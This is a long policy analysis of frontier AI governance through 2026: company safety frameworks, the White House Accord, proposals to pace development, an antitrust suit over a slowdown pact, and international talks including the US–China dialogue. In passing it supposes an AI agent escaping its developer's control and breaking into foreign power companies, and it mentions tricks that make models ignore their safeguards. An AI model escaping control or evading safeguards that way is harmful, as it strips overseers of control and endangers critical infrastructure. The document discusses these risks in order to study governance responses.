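The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 promised more. Each would decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. The group was also more international. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the last companies had joined by February 2025.

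By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one, as had two of the four later joiners, Magic and Nvidia. Four companies are too few to show much about whether joining late matters. Nationality seems to have mattered more. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three Chinese signatories among those without a framework, along with France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

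The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. Even among the twelve published frameworks, three set no capability thresholds, although thresholds were the main idea, and four contain no conditions for halting development.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. These scores reflect how much the companies promised, so they are closer to a measure of depth and are not comparable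 with the figures of Wang and colleagues, who assessed whether companies had kept their promises.

Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. Several judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry at once. If one developer releases a dangerous model, the others can argue that theirs add little further danger. Under this kind of conditional commitment, a single defector can weaken everyone's obligations.

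Still, legislators could build on the frameworks. The EU's code of practice for AI requires its signatories to supply a framework that meets set criteria, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. California can also fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but presumably also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

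### What the chief executives endorsed in September 2026

None of these commitments directly addressed the speed of development. In July 2026, senior staff at several laboratories signed a statement that competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must "pace the frontier" and proposing a three-step plan.

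His rivals responded the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI now operates as SpaceXAI, wrote within an hour that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. By evening, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

No one specified how fast progress should be. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Altman as saying that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders cannot check such a promise, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. The one specific pledge was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with office space, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally,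 and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Each company made its own promise and could withdraw it.

David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they had only wanted favourable regulation or an election-season stunt.

### What six companies agreed

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that a company training frontier models should have:

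1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

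Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. The Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign. AMD and Palantir are not known for training frontier models, so their missing signatures matter little. Those of Microsoft and Amazon are harder to dismiss, because both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the 2023 commitments.

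The Accord sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI and creates no legal duty, though it acknowledges that its measures might one day become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

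The parties also disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The bargaining models describe this problem, in which a leader promises a second stage and then finds the first deal satisfactory. Amodei needed a government willing to continue, but the Trump administration could already claim success.

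The process did at least get as far as setting dates. On 3 December, the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the results.

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
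| End of December 2026 | Give a timetable for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Apply minimum standards to those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to review its compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and a company could meet every deadline in the table without changing any of its models. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

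### What they asked for in November

Three days before that meeting, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leading laboratories again called for outside limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the frontier generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Under the proposal, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training runs or releases.

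In the same article, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that there was no way forward without regulation, although his company had not signed the Accord.

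These statements are easy to mistake for a second agreement. The companies wanted different things, and they addressed governments rather than one another.

| Measure | Backed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, internal checks and board oversight | The six Accord signatories | Agreed, voluntary, with dates |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, OpenAI | Separate promises; Anthropic has begun |
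| Slower frontier development | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | Endorsed, with no rate or date |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Anthropic | Proposed as law |
| Limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence | OpenAI | Proposed |
| A global pact on human control | Google DeepMind's chair | Endorsed |

Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. Amodei confirmed that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. This partly answers Sacks's dare, but no other company had promised to match the slowdown.

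### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less is a standard example. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, claiming that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers across the country.

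*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their case almost entirely from public statements, without any leaked emails. They treat the essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

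The plaintiffs reject the idea that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a line quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026). The judge refused the separation, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling does not decide whether the four companies agreed on anything. Their endorsements were vague, which is a weakness for safety but probably one of their better defences.

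Antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their reactions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the task force that meets the Accord's signatories, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Two of their predecessors under Joe Biden, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, were also unenthusiastic, so the reluctance is bipartisan.

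Kanter's reason was that the law doesn't forbid real collaboration on safety. In 2014, the two agencies stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they didn't share prices, output or business plans. By analogy, if OpenAI discovers a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards and tells Google, each company still decides for itself what to build and when. Customers get safer products and lose nothing. But if the two agree that neither will release a model before June, they have restricted output, and customers wait longer for a better product. A safety motive does not automatically make such an agreement lawful.

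This distinction makes pacing agreements legally risky. Pacing, like restraint in Schelling's whaling example, achieves little unless most of the others join in, so competitors most need an agreement where the antitrust risk is greatest. Conditional commitments carry the most risk, since "We will wait ninety days if the other four do" is very nearly what a plaintiff's lawyer would call an offer to form a cartel.

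Woodward's department is considering new guidance, and companies can already describe a planned collaboration to it and ask whether it would object. But guidance limits only whom the agencies pursue. Private plaintiffs could still sue, as the four subscribers did without federal encouragement. A statute would be much safer for the companies, which may be one reason Amodei and others now ask for legislation. If developers need a statute, they cannot finish the pacing stage of a company-first plan alone, and they need a government much earlier than they would for an agreement on testing.

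### Rules that only large firms can afford

When large companies ask for regulation, critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November proposals. He argued that a big laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of evaluators and audits, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

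If the required checks cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $40 million would spend 50%. A firm with dozens of small models would be even worse off if each model needed its own checks.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected less to the cost than to who would set the terms. He complained that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would decide the standards and the speed for everyone, behind an antitrust waiver. Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere competes with these laboratories and came last in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, but he may still be right. The scores from the 2023 commitments are what one would expect if the founding companies wrote terms that suited themselves, although they would look the same if those companies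 were simply more careful.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf is particularly doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

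The usual reply to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too. AI safety advocates have long worried that models anyone can download and customise may end up with few safeguards. This is a good reason not to exempt every small developer, but it doesn't lower the cost. Legislators can do that by exempting small companies, as California did when it applied its framework requirement only to large frontier developers, but this leaves out some dangerous models. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the risk better than one based on company size. A business that adapts a modest model to sort invoices would then pay nothing, while a small firm that trained a model able to help design a pathogen would have to pay for the checks.

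The charge of regulatory capture is much stronger against the proposed laws than against the Accord, which imposes nothing on companies that didn't sign. It is also weaker against rules that slow development than against paperwork requirements. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build the next would hold back the leading laboratories most, because they have the strongest models to use. But slowing everyone equally would help the leader stay in front, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading when Amodei wrote his essay. The best answer to Karpf's complaint about self-regulation is that Amodei now says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

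### Reach, depth, speed and durability

The Accord covers most of the leading American developers but none from other countries. The Seoul commitments had three Chinese signatories, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them. This gap is tolerable for audits, since having an auditor makes Google's models safer whatever DeepSeek does, but not for pacing. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals, and that beyond this point Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. If the lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, an American group could slow down by only about six months before it needed China to take part.

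Companies have most readily agreed to measures that require little of them. The Accord may go somewhat further because it addresses a real weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role and that most did not mention a dedicated risk executive. If all six signatories install auditors and board committees with power over releases, several will have changed how they work. But the deadlines set in December apply only to appointing these people, not to following their decisions.

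The Accord came together far faster than agreements in any other format in this history. Seventeen days passed between Amodei's essay and the signing, and the minimum standards are due about four months after that. At the growth rates in the UN panel's report, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks will grow by between half a doubling and a full doubling in those four months, so the schedule, though fast for diplomacy, is only just fast enough for AI. The comparison with other formats also overstates the companies' speed, because they had already spent years developing many of these practices and they left out pacing.

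Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments that companies had made in 2023. Wang and colleagues found those commitments half kept at the end of 2024, and by 2026 the White House was collecting signatures for a new text from a partly different group. A signatory of the Accord that falls behind a rival can drop its auditor and face only bad publicity, but in California it could be fined for abandoning its safety framework.

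## The record of AI talks among states

Developers need governments to make pacing lawful and to deal with foreign rivals, but governments have moved more slowly than the companies. Since November 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI in groups of 2, 7, 28 and 193. None of these meetings has produced a binding limit on what a developer may build. Several of the groups tried to grow, so their record gives some idea of what happens when states start with a few members.

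### From Bletchley to Delhi

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some British and American politicians objected to inviting China, but the hosts wanted all the leading AI powers there. The United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the EU, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day, a smaller group of like-minded governments, which did not include China, met the leading companies and agreed on plans for testing new models before release.

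At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe. China attended but did not sign. The ministers planned to develop proposals for discussion before the next summit, in Paris, but governments there adopted no thresholds.

By the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Trump had returned to office and France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the UK, two of the summit's founders, refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and weak on national security.

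At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed the declaration, which suggests that it required little.

| Summit | Date | Countries endorsing the main text | United States | China |
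|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul | May 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris | February 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Delhi | February 2026 | Nearly 90 | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories roughly tripled while the summits' focus moved away from severe risks. This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth, but each summit also had a new host with its own theme, and the US administration changed halfway through. Four summits are too few to tell these causes apart.

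The founders also could not make their text hard to weaken before others joined. Participants attended the AI summits by invitation rather than as members. Each host drafted a new declaration, and nobody had to accept the Bletchley text to attend the next summit.

### The network of safety institutes

The technical work stayed with a smaller group. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link the government institutes that test AI models, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China was not a member and set up its own AI safety association a few months later.

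The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. This work is more practical than anything in the summit declarations. Suppose British testers find that a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and Japanese testers find that it refuses 70%. The gap might come from the language, the wording of the requests or the way each team counts a refusal. Their governments can't apply a common rule until the testers know the cause.

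The network also survived the change of government in Washington. It still had the same ten members in December 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done earlier that year. Members do not automatically see what the others learn. The American institute, for example, gets access to unreleased models through its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and, since May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Tanner and colleagues report.

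One reason to keep such a group small is that a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains details that a government would not want to share with a rival. But leaving rivals out means the network does not establish whether Chinese models are safe, and a later agreement between the two countries would need a testing method that both trusted.

### Évian and Geneva

In June 2026, France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7's seven rich democracies at their summit in Évian. Few meetings have brought together so many heads of government and leading AI developers.

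The G7 leaders' meeting produced little on frontier AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' firmest commitments concerned children, such as making chatbots suit a user's age and acting together against AI-generated images of abuse. The leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's programme of voluntary guidance and reporting for developers, even though ministers had updated its reporting framework the month before. Conditions were good for a demanding agreement, since the group was a small one of allies and the companies were present, but the leaders did not try for one.

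Three weeks later the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Preparations took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

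The Dialogue had no power to impose rules, and its present mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year term, and its first report informed the talks. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some experts called the Geneva talks the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found them abstract.

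The Geneva talks still showed anyone planning a staged negotiation what most states that join late would ask for. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its members offered money. Similarly, many governments would probably want training and computing power in return for accepting rules on frontier AI.

### China's organisation and America's partnership

China offers some of that help through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). It is unclear whether any have ratified it or whether other countries have joined.

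Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa among the signatories of the organization (WAICO), but no member of the G7. Only four of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration are on the list: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. China has nearly all of the WAICO members' computing power. The founders want AI to be safe, beneficial and fair, but that aim does not oblige a Chinese developer to do anything differently.

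The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and called the organisation a natural development of a plan Xi announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He welcomed this smaller body but also defended the UN's own, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

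The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including Germany and the EU, bringing the total to 24. To benefit members, Washington plans grants of $1 million to $50 million, partly for a system that would speed trusted shipments through ports, beginning with Panama's. Hovi and colleagues would call this benefit to members a club good, and the group is growing much as their model would predict. However, Pax Silica promotes trade in AI hardware and asks for no restraint in what developers build.

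### The United States and China, May to September 2026

The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, have dealt with each other mostly outside these groups. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

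The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared hackers would exploit it. Keeping such models from non-state actors was a sensible place to begin, because neither government gains when a criminal gang obtains one, whereas each might gain from racing ahead if the other slowed down.

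Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the talks would go better if the governments discussed American chip exports separately. But access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for restraint, so separating the subjects also removes a possible bargain.

The dialogue grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two countries' trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and placed the dialogue under their existing economic consultations. Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington that week, with another round of talks to follow in November.

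If an AI agent escaped its American developer's control and began breaking into Chinese power companies, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning through an incident channel could stop China from retaliating. But the warning would also reveal what the agent could do and how badly its developer had failed, so either government would be tempted to wait after an incident of its own and hope the other did not notice.

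The United States and China have published almost no details of their channel for AI incidents. The White House did not say when it would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, the June 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the cable route.

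Neither government promised to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. So even if the channel works well, it will help the two countries deal with accidents while both continue to race.

### The November meetings in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, Bessent set a more ambitious agenda, saying the two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, ChinaTechNews reported. He had also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'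 for global governance*.

Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed and would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI or anything else that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on AI guardrails. He said AI might be "too super", so "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

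The two statements may be less contradictory than they sound. Trump seems willing to make a deal with the one country he regards as an equal in AI, but not to submit to a body where dozens of others have a say. This is minilateralism in Kahler's sense, except that Trump shows no interest in a wider institution around it.

Also on 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He added that competition between the countries would not affect this understanding, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the new understanding covers much more than the nuclear understanding of 2024.

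China's account is more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese state media report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems, and asks what would count as human involvement. A commander who confirms every strike is involved, but so is one who approves a drone operation in the morning and lets software choose its targets all afternoon, and a rule that allows both will change very little.

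The American and Chinese accounts have differed on other points since September.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| First session of the dialogue | To be held by November | Already held in September |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording but says "artificial intelligence" |
| Human control | Humans take part in all military decisions involving AI | AI stays under human control |
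| Wider purpose | The US opposes any "globalist" regulation | A pathway to global governance, with the UN at the centre |

The last difference matters most for a staged negotiation. A first group can plan how to approach latecomers only if its members want others to join, and here one of the two founders rejects that second stage.

The November round of the dialogue is also uncertain. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were still working out the agenda and participants. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It has not been established that the round took place on the 27th or produced anything, so it should not count as a success or a failure yet.

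Competition over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China may now care less about access to these chips. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China can legally buy, as the country builds up its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. But Washington has less to bargain with if China can do without American chips.

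The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could end it. The United States and China extended their tariff truce by only two months beyond 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump and Xi are likely to discuss the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time this year.

### The Manchester Compact

The UK will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham's government proposed four guardrails:

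1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails overlap with what leading companies already promise, and a government could check whether developers had complied. The first is much harder. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warned Burnham that current safety methods have significant limitations and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A developer that followed the first guardrail literally might have to stop building such systems until somebody found better methods, but if the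 signatories treat it as an aspiration, it will not constrain them.

Burnham's approach to reaching an agreement combines small-group talks with larger ones. At the UN in September, he said that the G20 had formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to settle principles that each country then carried out, and that the method had worked, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The method resembles the bargaining in the early GATT rounds.

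The G20 is a reasonable choice for this. It consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). It includes the United States and China, as well as five of WAICO's signatories. But it works by consensus, which gives every member something close to a veto, and the larger groups in Detemple and Kosfeld's study usually failed under such a rule.

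In November 2025, G20 leaders met in Johannesburg and adopted a declaration that called for AI to be human-centred and to serve development. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how the United States did not attend and refused to join the declaration. The other members could proceed because American participation would have made little of what they agreed more effective. But a compact on keeping control of frontier models would be nearly useless without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

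Burnham's difficulty is that Trump rejects global regulation and China wants the UN at the centre. He could write principles general enough for both to sign, as India did in Delhi, or insist on inspections and reporting that one of them might refuse. British officials seem to hope that middle powers can first agree among themselves. Enikos reports that an unnamed source told Politico success would be a huge victory for them. The same article compares the plan with the coalition of the willing for Ukraine, whose members have worked for almost two years on a security arrangement that is not yet in place.

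The timetable is a more immediate problem. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, fourteen months after Burnham's speech at the UN. At the rates in the UN panel's report, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks would grow fourfold to elevenfold in that time. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The G20 moved much faster in the crisis he cited. Its leaders set up the working groups in Washington in November 2008 and approved the results in London less than five months later, but by then banks were already failing.

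The UK can do some of the work sooner. It has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. An early text could become the draft that everyone negotiates from, as the joint American and Soviet draft did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UK, however, will have to persuade the superpowers to back its text, while the treaty draft already had their support.

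The Miami summit, which has not yet taken place, may add little. Enikos, citing Politico, reports that when Burnham takes over from Trump there, he will probably start private talks rather than make any substantial move on the Compact. This may be wise, since a public refusal from Trump would be hard to reverse, but it leaves less than a year for the negotiations.

### Whether small groups have fed larger ones

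Scientific assessment is the clearest example of a small format contributing to a larger one. The Bletchley governments commissioned a report on AI risks under Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's panel. The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two bodies' reports had helped governments in different forums converge on the same list of risks. This required no state to give anything up, and states that join later can use the findings as readily as the founders.

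Rules have not spread in the same way. If anything, the larger meetings have led to smaller groups. The Seoul summit produced the network of safety institutes and the companies' commitments, both of which went further than the ministers' statement.

| Format | Early size | Later size | Did it become more demanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries, 2023 | Nearly 90 endorsements, 2026 | No, and the focus on severe risks faded |
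| Safety institutes | 10 members, 2024 | 10 members, late 2025 | Somewhat, through joint testing |
| Pax Silica | 14 signatories before June 2026 | 24 after it | It concerns supply chains, not restraint |
| United States and China | 2, 2024 | 2, 2026 | Perhaps, if the channel and the military understanding are real |

Groups grew when joining required little or brought a benefit. The group that did the most technical work stayed the same size, and the two countries that could do the most about pacing have not invited others to join them.

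China founded a rival to the safety network, which had excluded it, but it would probably have wanted an organisation of its own anyway. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the network first met. Exclusion may still have helped China recruit other countries that felt left out.

The groups' memberships also overlap, even though their sponsors are rivals. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's agreement in July. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. So far these countries can take chips from one side and training from the other because the two sides' rules do not conflict. If WAICO and the safety institutes adopted different tests for the same models, it would become harder to belong to both, and developers would have reason to prefer the easier test.

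Most of the formats are too new to judge by results. WAICO's agreement is less than five months old, and the Compact is still a proposal. The US–China channel may be the easiest to assess in the coming months, even if no serious accident occurs. The two governments could name the officials who will staff it, define the incidents that require an alert and send each other a practice message. If they do none of this before their trade truce expires in January, the channel will probably not be ready when somebody needs it.

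## Proposals for the order of AI talks

An incident hotline is far less than the agreement that most advocates of pacing want. They have suggested starting with the democracies, the United States alone, the United States and China together, the middle powers, or the whole UN. Every plan eventually requires agreement from someone with good reasons to refuse, and the plans differ mainly in who that is and what might change their mind.

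### Democracies first

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate its members' AI rules and control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would share this equipment freely with one another and deny it to adversaries. They would also defend one another against attacks that use AI, and spread AI's benefits by, for example, aligning their procedures for approving new medicines. Like-minded democracies would start the coalition, and other countries could join once they were prepared to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually belong. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition will at least be in the best position to contain and outcompete the repressive governments outside.

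This proposal resembles Nordhaus's climate club, but uses chips instead of tariffs as leverage, which gives it much less influence over China than over countries without their own chip industry. The coalition is open to everyone in principle, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The Chinese Communist Party would almost certainly refuse that condition, so China, the most important latecomer, would stay out.

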